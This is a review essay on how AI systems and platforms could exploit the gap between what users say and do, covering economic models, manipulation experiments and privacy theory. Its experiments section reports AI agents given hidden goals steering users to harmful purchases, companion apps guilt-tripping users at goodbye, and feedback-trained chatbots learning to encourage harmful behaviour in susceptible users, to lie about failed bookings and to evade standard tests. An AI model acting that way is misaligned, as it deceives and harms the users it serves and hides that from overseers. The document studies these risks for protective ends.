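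The operator can also learn about p by changing the app's design. If many users leave immediately after a reminder to take a break, system 1 was probably keeping them there. If autoplay lengthens sessions of celebrity gossip much more than those of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

### Harm from a platform that means well

Kleinberg and colleagues draw a lesson that is almost the opposite of a warning about gap models, because the platform in their paper harms its users by lacking one. It wants them to be happy but, with no model of their inner conflict, treats long sessions as proof that they are. A well-meaning third party, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders the feed, would make the same mistake if it had only the same log.

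A platform that did model the conflict could do better. For example, a break reminder gives system 2 a chance to regain control. It can help someone who has had enough to stop, while making little difference to someone who still wants more videos. The platform could therefore use reminders where p is high and leave other users alone. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend removing all moreish content, since some of it is also valuable. They also don't recommend only minimising the time people regret, because someone who never visits has no regrets but gets no benefit from the platform.

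An operator can therefore use the same estimate of p to help Mara or to exploit her. If it can change only p, it will try to reduce the number of videos she watches from nine to five when optimising for her net benefit, or increase it to ten when optimising for videos watched. Refusing to model the conflict is not safe either, because a platform that relies on session length can reach the second result by accident. However, when content is hardly moreish and of roughly equal value throughout, maximising session length serves users nearly as well as maximising their benefit, so a gap model would add little.

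All of this is theory. The paper doesn't estimate p for any real platform, and it leaves out habits that build up from one visit to the next. Only experiments can establish how easily an AI agent could raise p for a particular person.

### Products that look better than they are

Operators can also profit when people are slow to notice that they made a bad purchase. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) model a platform that knows which products are *glossy*, meaning that they will make a misleadingly good impression on a user. A mobile game may be glossy because it has attractive graphics and lets new players win easily. Other products may be glossy because their costs are hidden or arrive late.

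In the model, each product is either good (worth 1) or bad (worth 0). A user who buys a bad product eventually gets bad news about it, but not while it is glossy. The longer she goes without bad news, the more she thinks the product is worth, and the platform always charges that much. The platform can tell which products are glossy from its data on similar people. The user knows that glossy products exist but doesn't realise that the platform can identify them, so she learns nothing from what it chooses to offer her.

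Suppose that Mara gives every product an even chance of being good, and that half of the bad ones start out glossy. Without the extra data, the platform knows no more than she does, and her estimates are right on average. With the data, it can use what it knows in two ways:

- **It can offer her a glossy product.** The platform knows that this product is worth 0. If the gloss never wore off, her estimate and the price would climb from 0.50 towards 0.67, and she would lose everything she paid.
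- **It can offer her a product that isn't glossy.** With the glossy products ruled out, the average worth of the rest is 0.67, but she starts by paying only 0.50. She gains from the platform's knowledge without being aware of it.

The platform's choice depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, bad news soon arrives and the price drops to zero, so the platform earns more by steering the user to a product that is more likely to be good. If it lasts, the glossy product is the safer source of income, because the user might discover that a product without gloss is bad.

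Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the extra data make users better off on average when glossiness fades fast enough, and worse off when it lasts long enough. The platform's profit rises in both cases, so its eagerness to collect data is no guide to whether the data will help its users. When glossiness lasts and users can hardly tell the products apart at first, adding more products to an already large range also lowers users' welfare, because the platform is more likely to find something glossy to sell them.

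The paper's model is about misjudging products rather than giving in to impulses, but the two can overlap. If Mara buys comforts on instalments after late shifts, she may enjoy them for months before she notices how much the payments have reduced her deposit, which makes those purchases glossy for her. An operator with a gap model could learn this about Mara herself, whereas the platform in the paper relies on data about people like her.

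### Contracts for people who misjudge their self-control

Gyms profited from the gap between intentions and behaviour long before anyone could model it for each customer. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three American health clubs for about three years. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average and paid more than $17 a visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. Four in five would have saved money by paying per visit, and the average member in this group paid $1,400, about $600 more than necessary.

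Overconfidence would explain the choice. In a survey, members predicted they would go 9.5 times a month, while actual attendance was 4.17. At 9.5 visits, a $75 monthly fee would have come to about $8 a visit, and the contract would have been a good deal.

Members also behaved as if they overestimated how promptly they would cancel. The monthly contract renewed automatically, and on average 2.3 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract. Members without a subsidy paid an average of $187 for this period. People on monthly contracts paid extra for the right to leave at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than those who had signed up for a year.

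Another possible explanation is that a member who knows her self-control is weak chooses a flat fee on purpose, because it makes each extra visit free and so encourages her to go. But DellaVigna and Malmendier calculate that such a member would take less than about two weeks, on average, to cancel a contract she no longer used. Members might also not have known about the cheaper option, so the researchers tested this with 1,566 people whose health insurer had told them in writing that they could pay $6 a visit. They still chose the monthly contract and paid $10.31 a visit. Pressure from sales staff could explain much of the behaviour, but not the inflated predictions of attendance.

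The clubs offered everyone the same choice of contracts and didn't need to know who was overconfident. *Naïveté-Based Discrimination* (Heidhues and Kőszegi, 2017) examines what changes when a firm does know. In its introductory example, a bank sets an account fee and a charge for each dollar of overdraft. Careful customers overdraw only when it is worth the charge. Naive customers expect to do the same, but they also overdraw by $2 through mistakes such as mistiming a bill, and get no benefit from it.

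Naive customers don't expect to make these mistakes and won't pay for them in advance through the account fee, so the bank has to raise the overdraft charge instead. But a high charge also discourages useful overdrafts, which makes the account less attractive and forces the bank to lower the account fee. The surer the bank is that a customer is naive, the more a high charge is worth the lower account fee.

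If half of the customers are naive, the model gives the following results in dollars per customer:

| Market and offer | Charge per dollar of overdraft | Net benefit, naive | Net benefit, careful | Average bank profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bank, same offer for all | 1 | −2 | 0 | 5.50 |
| One bank, tailored offers | 2 for naive, 0 for careful | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| Full competition, same offer for all | 1 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 0 |
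| Full competition, tailored offers | 2 for naive, 0 for careful | 3 | 5 | 0 |

When there is only one bank, its ability to recognise naive customers doubles their loss. At a charge of $2, they expect never to overdraw, and then pay $4 for their mistakes. Information about what customers value would have a different effect. If some customers overdrew more because they found it useful, a bank that could identify them would drop their overdraft charge to zero and raise their account fee, which they would knowingly pay.

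In some markets, tailored offers don't reduce total welfare. Some mobile phone plans charge heavily for extra minutes, and careful customers avoid the charge by giving up calls they would have liked to make. A provider that can recognise these customers has no reason to charge them for extra minutes, so they make the calls. Naive customers still pay the charge. Heidhues and Kőszegi find no case in which recognising naivety makes some people better off and nobody worse off. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that firms do this, but think it likely.

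### When competition or learning removes the profit

Competition can remove a firm's profit without ending the exploitation. In the bank example, a rival can't attract naive customers by advertising a lower overdraft charge, because those customers don't expect to pay it. Banks compete on the account fee instead, and may pay people to open an account. This returns the money to customers as a group, but the overdraft charge doesn't fall.

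Tailored offers then leave both groups worse off. When everyone gets the same offer, the charges that naive customers incur by mistake help pay for careful customers' cheap accounts. Careful customers lose this subsidy once banks can tell the groups apart. Naive customers get their own money back through a lower account fee, but the higher overdraft charge discourages them from using overdrafts that would have been useful.

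Competition is weaker still when each firm has private knowledge of which of its own customers are naive. Johnen (2015) finds that this gives firms a reason to avoid undercutting each other, and that disclosing customer information to all firms would leave consumers better off. But every bank in the market would then learn which customers manage money poorly, which is a serious loss of privacy.

Ali Makhdoumi, who worked on the glossiness model, has the opposite worry about shared data. He warns in Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that competition could make manipulation worse, because a user who joins several platforms gives each of them data to exploit. The two views are compatible, since Johnen is concerned with competition on price and Makhdoumi with what platforms recommend. Acemoglu and colleagues see some promise in new platforms that can credibly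 commit to using data differently. *A model of behavioral manipulation*, an earlier summary of their work, is more doubtful and says the effect of competition may depend on whether consumers recognise that manipulation is possible.

The two-system model also suggests that competition protects users only if they are alert. A better alternative makes Mara's time more valuable. If W rose from 1 to 1.5, she would tolerate only about 1.7 unwanted videos instead of five, and an operator that wanted to keep her would have to lower p from 5/6 to about 0.63. But if she doesn't foresee the unwanted videos, she won't count them when she compares the two options. Without a good alternative, even perfect foresight wouldn't restore her full benefit, since the operator could still hold p just under the point where she would quit.

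Experience can teach people to foresee such costs, but the gym study suggests that experience helps more when a contract ends by default. Annual contracts expired unless the member signed up again. Members who had rarely gone tended to drop out, and the average cost per visit fell from $15.22 in the first year to $11.32 among those who stayed for a second, though the second-year figure comes from only 35 people. Under the monthly contract, which continued unless the member cancelled, the average cost per visit rose from $17.27 in the first six months to $22.56 in the next six.

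Discovering that one product is bad may not help a consumer much either because, as Makhdoumi points out, the platform can switch to another. To escape, she has to learn that the platform's offers depend on what it knows about her. Acemoglu and colleagues note that if users treated any offer other than the product they rated highest as a sign of manipulation, the platform could no longer use its extra information. Mara would then be safe from glossy products, but she would also turn down recommendations that would have led her to better ones.

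## What experiments show about exploiting unacknowledged motives

The economic models assume that an operator can influence what a user does, and can do so more profitably if it knows the user. To test the second assumption, researchers need two versions of an AI system that have the same goal and differ only in the information they have about the user. Most experiments lack this comparison, so they can show that a system steers people but not whether personal information makes it better at steering them.

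### Agents with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people three decisions each. Some participants decided about purchases, such as which fitness tracker to buy, and the others about emotional problems, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Every decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For purchases, the harmful options were a likely scam, a product that exceeded the shopper's needs and budget, and a cheap product whose subscription fees eventually pushed it over budget. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

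All three agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The neutral agent had instructions to help the participant. The manipulative agent had hidden instructions to promote one of the harmful options, and the third agent had the same instructions plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Decision and agent | Shifted to a harmful option | Shifted to the good option |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
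| Purchase, manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Purchase, manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional, manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional, manipulative with tactics | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden goal made a large difference to these rates, but the list of tactics hardly changed them. The paper's abstract gives different figures for harmful shifts in purchases (35.8% with the neutral agent and 62.3% with the manipulative one), but the difference between the agents is large in both sets of figures. Harmful shifts also include moves from one harmful option to another, so the rates overstate how often an agent talked someone out of a good choice.

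Few participants seem to have noticed the manipulation. Among those deciding about purchases, 87% described the manipulative agent as helpful, and 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. With the tactics, 29% mentioned such signs. Among those making emotional decisions, 8% mentioned them without the tactics and 10% with the tactics.

The trial can't show what personal knowledge contributed, because every agent had the participant's personality scores. The manipulative agents also had instructions to consider the vulnerabilities that go with those traits. The agent with tactics did adapt to the type of decision, which is different from adapting to the person. It appealed to pleasant feelings in 46% of its replies about emotional problems and 30% of those about purchases.

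Participants' own motives also had little chance to affect their choices. The researchers wrote the requests in advance, including the shopper's needs and budget, and nobody spent their own money. If Mara took part, she would be choosing a fitness tracker for an imaginary shopper, not comforting herself after a bad shift. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded people with a current physical or mental illness, who may be easier to exploit. Participants with lower self-esteem made more harmful shifts in purchases, but the researchers tested many characteristics, so the link may be a coincidence.

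### A detailed profile that added little

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, made the comparison the earlier trial lacked, but measured opinions rather than choices. Their 1,035 participants each picked an everyday question about a topic such as money, health or relationships. They rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100, discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

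Some agents had a hidden goal that would harm the user, such as encouraging emotional dependence on the chatbot or steering the user towards sponsored products. Others had a hidden goal that would benefit the user, such as pointing out cheaper alternatives, and control agents had no hidden goal. In half of the experimental groups, the agent also had a profile of the participant, based on questionnaires about background, personality, values and life goals.

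When the goal was harmful, beliefs moved towards it by an average of 9.70 points without the profile and 10.38 points with it. The 0.68-point difference could easily be chance. The reported results imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −4 to 5 points, which rules out a very large increase from the profile but not a moderate one.

The agents used their profiles, but this did not clearly make them more persuasive. Human annotators rated how personalised a small sample of conversations was on a scale from 1 to 5. Among agents with a hidden goal, those with a profile averaged 3.83 and those without one averaged 2.00.

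Participants' beliefs hardly changed when the goal was beneficial, with or without a profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants already agreed with the beneficial statements, which left less room for change. Harmful messages may therefore not be more persuasive in themselves.

Profiles also did little to improve predictions of belief changes. Four language models predicted each participant's second rating from the conversation and the first rating. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.38 to 0.46. Adding personal information raised the correlation for one model from 0.38 to 0.42 and changed the others by less than 0.01.

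Earlier evidence on tailoring is mixed. Shen and colleagues cite Matz and colleagues (2024), who found that matching messages to psychological traits can make them more persuasive, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), who found mixed gains from tailoring political messages that were already persuasive without it. Shen and colleagues also cite Salvi and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model given a little demographic data persuaded people better than human opponents did in debates. But this comparison does not separate the value of the data from the model's general skill at arguing.

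One explanation for the disagreement is that tailoring adds less when the general message is already strong. Another is that a conversation supplies much of the same information as a profile. In the Puppet experiment, even an agent without a profile could read the user's question and every reply. If a user writes that she has nobody to talk to, the agent learns more about her present state than it would from an extraversion score.

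The profile may also have contained the wrong kind of information. Participants supplied all of it themselves, so it recorded what they said about their personalities and values, not where their choices differed from what they said. The result is good evidence against assuming that any detailed profile makes an agent much more persuasive, but it is weaker evidence about gap models because none of the agents had one.

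### Steering choices without identifying a motive

A system can steer someone's choices by predicting them, even without information about why the person makes them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan demonstrated this with simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020). For the first game, they trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people to predict what a player would do next. They then trained a second program, the *adversary*, to steer the network's simulated choices, and had it play against 157 new people.

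In each round, a player chose the left or right square and found out whether it held a small reward. The adversary placed rewards to steer the player towards one square, but had to put exactly 25 in each over the game. Players chose the adversary's target square 70% of the time, whereas equal rewards might suggest 50%.

The adversary achieved this through timing. Players saw only what was behind the square they picked, so the adversary could hide rewards behind the other one. Suppose it is steering a player towards the left square and finds 25 rounds in which she is 90% likely to choose left. If it places the 25 right-hand rewards in those rounds, she will discover only 2.5 of them on average. If it places the 25 left-hand rewards in rounds with the same odds, she will discover 22.5. She would then have good reason to think that the left square holds more rewards, even though each has 25.

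This adversary did use personal knowledge, since the network updated its predictions after each of the player's choices and the adversary adjusted the rewards accordingly. In one simulation, the player tended to switch back to the favoured square after finding nothing behind the other one. The adversary then placed a reward behind the square the player had just left. However, Dezfouli and colleagues did not test a version without individual tracking, so the 70% figure doesn't show how much the tracking added.

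In their second game, the adversary modestly increased players' errors without any information about them as individuals. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes. It had learned from 770 earlier players that people made more mistakes on the rare shape later in the game, so it moved more of the rare shapes towards the end. The 139 new players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

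In a third game, which involved trust, a player could invest up to 20 units in each of ten rounds. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to return. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, the adversary returned large shares early on to win the player's trust, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When its goal was a fair outcome, it used the same model of human behaviour to narrow the difference between its own earnings and the player's.

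None of these adversaries had anything like the "inferred motive" field in Mara's entry. But the games' rewards were tiny, and players had no reason to care which square they picked. Getting people to favour the left square is much easier than getting them to spend money they want to save.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied a more everyday choice, whether to stop chatting. A user who says goodbye is stating a preference to leave. But companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai, which offer AI characters as friends or partners, can earn more from advertising and subscriptions when people use them longer.

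The researchers first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Farewells appeared in 12% to 23% of conversations in three data sets, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. A farewell gives an app a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

They then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, simulating a user, exchanged four messages with the app's character and said goodbye. Across 1,200 farewells, 37% of the apps' replies used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at something interesting still to come, and others described the character physically holding the user back. The test can't show whether companies designed these replies or the underlying models learned them in training.

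In experiments with a total of 3,300 American adults, De Freitas and colleagues tested similar farewells in controlled chats. The manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The typical effect was smaller, and because people usually write little after saying goodbye, even a large multiple may represent a short delay.

Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra engagement. Some people stayed to find out what the character had to say, others apparently to object to being held back. In the two-system model, the goodbye reflects system 2's decision to stop, and the app's reply makes system 1 more likely to continue the chat anyway. If people don't enjoy the extra time, they may well not endorse it on reflection, which would make the reply exploitative.

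The tactics also have a downside for the operator. In the final experiment, they made participants more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would stop using the app, and to speak badly of it. Needy and coercive messages had the worst effects. An operator that considers only the length of the current chat could therefore lose users over time.

The user's goodbye triggered all of these messages, so an app could use them without a profile. An app with a gap model might detect that one user stays out of guilt and another out of curiosity, and choose its reply accordingly. That could make the tactics more effective or help the operator avoid the ones that drive a particular user away. But the large effects in these experiments are not evidence that such tailoring works.

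### Training that rewards different treatment

An operator can unintentionally create a system that targets susceptible users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they updated the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely and poorly rated kinds less likely, then repeated the process with the updated model.

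In one setting, the simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a small group gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when this group made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the behaviour in that group while giving the other users appropriate advice.

The chatbot needed personal knowledge because the two groups rewarded opposite replies. Treating everyone alike would have earned it bad ratings from one group or the other, so it used clues in each user's background to decide which reply to give. This is a kind of gap model, but it exists only in the chatbot's learned behaviour, so users and auditors have no entry to read.

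The clues were probably much clearer than they would be in real life, because another AI model wrote the backgrounds and was told to suggest that the susceptible users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also emerged when the groups differed in other ways, but real users may not differ so consistently. The earlier detector was right about only 15% of the people it flagged. If a chatbot relied on it and encouraged everyone it flagged, it would mostly receive bad ratings, and the training would discourage this behaviour. Unlike a shop sending offers, a chatbot that learns from ratings has to identify susceptible users fairly accurately before targeting them improves its ratings.

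Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harmful behaviour. Adding examples of safe conduct to the training data had little effect on the therapy chatbot, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings but not in others. Where a chatbot had learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

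Standard tests could also miss the problem. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for toxic language and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). The test questions didn't contain the clues that triggered the harmful replies. When the researchers had a model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified the encouragement as good for the user, so its explanations would not reliably reveal the targeting either.

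The main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, although the researchers saw similar harmful behaviour in other models with up to 27 billion. These experiments also involved no real users. The later experiments by Sabour, Shen and their colleagues did involve real people, but gave the agents their hidden goals in written instructions, so they don't show whether training on real people's ratings would produce the same targeting.

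### Why impulses may depend more on personal knowledge

Tailoring a message to someone could add little to its power to change their opinion but a lot to its power to trigger an impulse. A good argument for a savings account, for example, may convince many people for similar reasons. An agent can also find out during the conversation what someone is worried about, which makes a stored profile less useful.

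An impulsive purchase may depend more on timing than on argument. Mara already likes soft blankets and doesn't need anyone to persuade her. Suppose that she has 40 free hours a week, three of them after late shifts, and that the shop can send her one offer. The offer has a 20% chance of leading to a purchase after a late shift and a 2% chance at any other time. If the shop picks one of her free hours at random, the chance of a sale is:

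(3 × 20% + 37 × 2%) / 40 = 3.35%

If the shop waits until after a late shift, the chance is 20%, about six times as high. The wording and her opinion of blankets are the same in both cases. A personality profile would hardly help the shop choose the hour, but a dated record of her purchases would. With a notification, the operator also can't learn about her over a ten-turn conversation, so what it already knows matters more.

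Personal knowledge would be less valuable if the shop could send Mara an offer every hour, since one would reach her at the right time anyway. It matters most when she would mute a shop that contacted her too often. It also matters when the same message has opposite effects on different people, as in the simulations with the therapy chatbot. In the Puppet experiment, by contrast, a general approach may have worked reasonably well on most participants.

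This explains how both sets of findings could be true, but it doesn't show that gap models make people easier to exploit. The companion-app experiments found that general appeals can influence behaviour too, and the first game with the adversary had no version without individual tracking. There is better evidence that an AI system can steer people towards a hidden goal than that it needs to understand their motives to do so.

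### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would compare a gap model with an equally detailed model of what people say they want. Otherwise, a gap model might seem effective only because the agent has more information of any kind. A good design would give the same language model the same goal in every group and change only the record it receives:

| Group | What the agent receives about each participant |
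|---|---|
| No record | Only the current conversation |
| Stated preferences | Goals, tastes and budget in the participant's own words |
| Choices | A dated log of choices with no explanation |
| Gap model | Differences between words and choices, with inferred motives |
| Wrong gap model | The gap model of another participant |

The records would all need to be about the same length. If the gap model worked better than the log of choices, naming a motive would have helped the agent beyond what the pattern of choices provided. If the wrong gap model worked just as well as the right one, the agent's advantage would come from sounding personal, or from motives that most people share, rather than from understanding the participant.

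The experiment should measure real purchases with participants' own money, since opinions and hypothetical purchases may not predict what someone does after a bad shift. It should also ask participants a week later whether they stand by what they bought, because a gap model that led to more purchases might have helped people find things they were glad to own.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If 20% of people bought something when the agent had their stated preferences and 25% did when it had a gap model, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Operators that already test different messages on their users could easily find enough participants, but they would have little commercial reason to publish evidence that they can exploit people.

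Deliberately selling people things they will regret also raises an ethical problem. Researchers could avoid it by giving the agents a goal that participants have agreed to, such as saving more, and testing which record helps most. But if participants had little room to change, as may have happened with the beneficial goals in the Puppet experiment, a helpful goal could make a gap model look weaker than it is. Researchers could reduce that problem by recruiting people who, like Mara, want to save but keep failing to.

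## Inferred motives as a privacy harm

An operator can learn something intimate about Mara without selling her anything and without her telling it a secret. She may not mind the assistant having her receipts or her shift calendar, but she might mind a great deal about a record that she shops for comfort, which it could infer by combining them. Journalists at The Straits Times tested a similar kind of inference by giving three chatbots a few everyday questions that Marcus, a character they had made up, might ask. The chatbots correctly inferred many of his traits, including his age, job and emotional state. The questions may have held clearer clues than a real person's, since the journalists wrote them with those traits in mind. But people do reveal things they never state, and a definition of privacy as secrecy can't explain why inferring those things might wrong them.

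### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, proposed a definition of privacy that fits such cases better. She tied privacy to *contextual integrity*, which means that information flows in line with the norms of the setting in which people share it. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a medical setting, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary. Each setting also has norms about who may pass information on.

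On this view, sharing information is not in itself a loss of privacy. Tenants routinely tell landlords about their finances, and nobody's privacy suffers. But someone whose friend tells others about her troubled marriage has good reason to be angry, even though she told the friend freely. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes a flow of information by five parameters. Here they are for Mara:

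| Parameter | Her receipts reach the assistant | A lender buys the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Mara | Mara |
| Sender | The shop | The operator |
| Recipient | Her assistant | A lender |
| Type of information | What she bought and when | What she needs emotionally |
| Transmission principle (the condition on the flow) | To help her keep track of spending | For money, without telling her |

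Everything except the subject has changed, so her acceptance of the flow on the left says nothing about the one on the right.

Norms don't settle every case. Those governing what a doctor may repeat developed over centuries, but people have had only a few years to get used to AI assistants, which may act as secretary, shop and confidant in a single evening. People may also come to expect profiling if operators do it for long enough. Nissenbaum's theory addresses this by counting only legitimate norms and holding that each setting has a purpose, such as curing disease in healthcare. If Mara uses the assistant to save for a flat, telling a lender about her weak moments works against that purpose. This helps less when people disagree about the purpose, which Nissenbaum says is common.

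In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum also asks whether norms for raw data are enough to govern what others infer from it. In Mara's case they are not, because a purchase and an emotional need are different types of information. Nissenbaum sees a harder problem with mouse clicks and bare GPS coordinates, which have no apparent meaning on their own, so the norms don't apply to them at all. For example, an assistant might record how long Mara spends on a page of blankets, and she would have no settled expectation about that number until someone used it to infer something about her.

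### A fact the person doesn't know

People usually protect a private fact by choosing whom to tell. An employee who plans to leave her husband, for example, can at least read about other cities on a different device. But someone who has never noticed that she shops for comfort can't hide it, and she can't tell which messages or orders reveal it.

Consent has the same problem. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, criticises the usual practice of showing people a privacy policy and asking them to agree. This practice assumes people can understand every fact relevant to the choice, and clearer policies won't make that true. When a motive is unacknowledged, one of the facts the user lacks is about herself. Mara can agree to let the assistant look for patterns in her spending, but she can't weigh the consequences of it finding this one.

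Consent can still have value when a user doesn't know which motives a model will infer. A patient who agrees to a scan doesn't know the result, but he knows roughly what the scan could find, the doctor reports the result to him, and he has a say in who else hears it. An operator could make similar promises before it looks for motives, but a user who merely switches on "personalisation" has received none of them.

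It also matters who learns of the motive first. If the operator does, it can act on the motive before Mara can take precautions. She may then find out from an advert or another person, at a moment she didn't choose.

### The comparison with friends and therapists

Friends regularly notice each other's motives, often before the person who has them does, and therapists do this as part of their work. Tact depends on it too, so inferring a hidden motive can't be enough on its own to invade someone's privacy. But friendship and therapy have features that an operator's relationship with its users may lack.

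A patient goes to a therapist to be understood, so inferring the patient's motives is part of the therapist's job. The therapist can discuss the inference with the patient, has a duty to keep it confidential, and doesn't earn a commission from shops. Cuthbertson reports in *Oversharing with AI* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has acknowledged that conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor have legal privilege, but users' conversations with ChatGPT do not.

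A friend has no comparable legal duty, but Mara knows roughly what her friend has seen and a good deal about the friend in return. The friend also forgets things and can't search ten years of receipts. If the friend told a lender about Mara's late-night shopping, she would violate Mara's privacy, even though she had noticed the habit innocently.

An assistant could meet many of these conditions by keeping its inferences on Mara's own phone, discussing them with her and using them only for goals she has set. But she would find it hard to check whether it did, and a kind manner would not be reliable evidence. *Power of Words* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025), a study of 84 users, found that people rated chatbots designed to draw out private facts as more empathetic and trustworthy.

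An operator may also infer a motive, store it and do nothing with it. Under contextual integrity, this can count as a violation if it was inappropriate for the operator to know the motive. Someone who cares only about consequences would reply that Mara has lost nothing yet. The disagreement matters less the longer the record is kept, because it becomes more likely that someone will steal it, buy the company that holds it, or find a new use for it.

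### What ChatGPT remembered about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT stores about its users. Eighty people used their right under European data-protection law to get copies of their ChatGPT histories, then donated them to research. The histories contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the participants.

ChatGPT created 96% of the entries without a request. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" and "store", and found an explicit request in only 84 cases. They may have missed a few unusually worded requests, but hardly enough to change the overall finding. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to select and save useful details, so creating entries without a request does not breach it. However, users shaped their records mostly through what they happened to mention.

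Personal data, as European law defines it, appeared in 28% of the entries, and 7% contained data from the law's more sensitive categories, most often health. More than half of the participants had at least one sensitive entry. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o classified the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample. OpenAI says it has trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive information without being asked.

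The sorting was more reliable for psychological content (93% agreement), which GPT-4o found in 52% of the entries. Nearly three-quarters of these entries recorded a desire, which could be any preference or goal, and 14% recorded an emotion. Some were intimate, such as one about a user who sometimes felt lonely despite having friends and family. But the study doesn't show that ChatGPT had identified a motive its user hadn't noticed.

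Most entries seem to repeat what the user said. On average, 84% of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, though the paper describes this figure as the share of entries directly grounded in the user's words. The average falls to 47% when the comparison covers only the message that triggered the entry. Shared words are also weak evidence that an entry preserves the user's meaning. One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana, which is plausible but not stated in the message.

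A second test better distinguishes memory from inference. GPT-4o classified 77% of the entries as things users had stated directly or in other words, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak or no support, although some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. By this count, at most 23% of the entries were inferences rather than memories, and many of those were probably as modest as the one about Nirvana.

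The comparison with a user's full history included earlier memory entries, so an early mistake could count as support for a later one. If ChatGPT had once recorded that Mara shops for comfort, a second entry with the same claim would have seemed well supported.

The study's percentages describe an earlier version of ChatGPT's memory, which OpenAI has since updated, and its participants were few and mostly from the United States and Europe. The study is good evidence that an assistant can accumulate intimate material while its users hardly take part, but much weaker evidence that assistants already hold gap models.

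Dash and colleagues also built a tool, Attribution Shield, to reduce what a message reveals about the user. It predicts the memory that a message could produce, warns the user if that memory is sensitive, and suggests a different wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" They tested two versions on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% of one version's rewordings and all of the other's revealed less. Two of the researchers judged that ChatGPT's answers were still as useful for 87% and 91% of the messages.

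The test was small, and it measured what the new wording attributes to the user, not what an operator could still infer. Someone who asks every night for a week how to quit cannabis, for example, is probably asking for himself. The tool would help Mara even less, because the evidence of her motive is the timing of her orders, which she can't reword.

### How an agent's choices reveal its records

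Even if an operator keeps Mara's record secure, an assistant that adapts its choices to that record can reveal information about her to anyone who deals with it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, tested how much an outsider, such as a company that provides a service to the user, could infer from an agent's choices. The outsider made only ordinary requests and had no access to the user's account or stored data. In one case, an agent answered a request for lesser-known places in Iceland with spots that suited a photographer, and the outsider correctly inferred that the user was interested in travel photography.

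The method scored 0.619 on a scale where 1 means recovering every stored claim and adding no false ones, while the best earlier method scored 0.100. On commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, the new method averaged 0.500 and the best alternative 0.180. These tests used invented users and only 20 items per service, all of which the service had definitely kept. The results therefore don't show how exposed real users are.

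The published examples concern tastes and needs rather than unacknowledged motives. A motive might be harder to recover because it can influence many kinds of choice. But the outsider only has to work out what the assistant has recorded about Mara, not what she really wants, and it will copy any mistakes in that record.

Defences helped only partly. Two screened each reply separately, but after 16 follow-up requests the outsider still recovered about 65% and 90% as much as with no defence. A stricter method compared each choice with the one the agent would have made without the personal information, and withheld choices that revealed too much. It reduced the average score to 0.187 but made the agents worse at personalised tasks. This conflict is hard to avoid because the choices that reveal the record are often the ones that make it useful.

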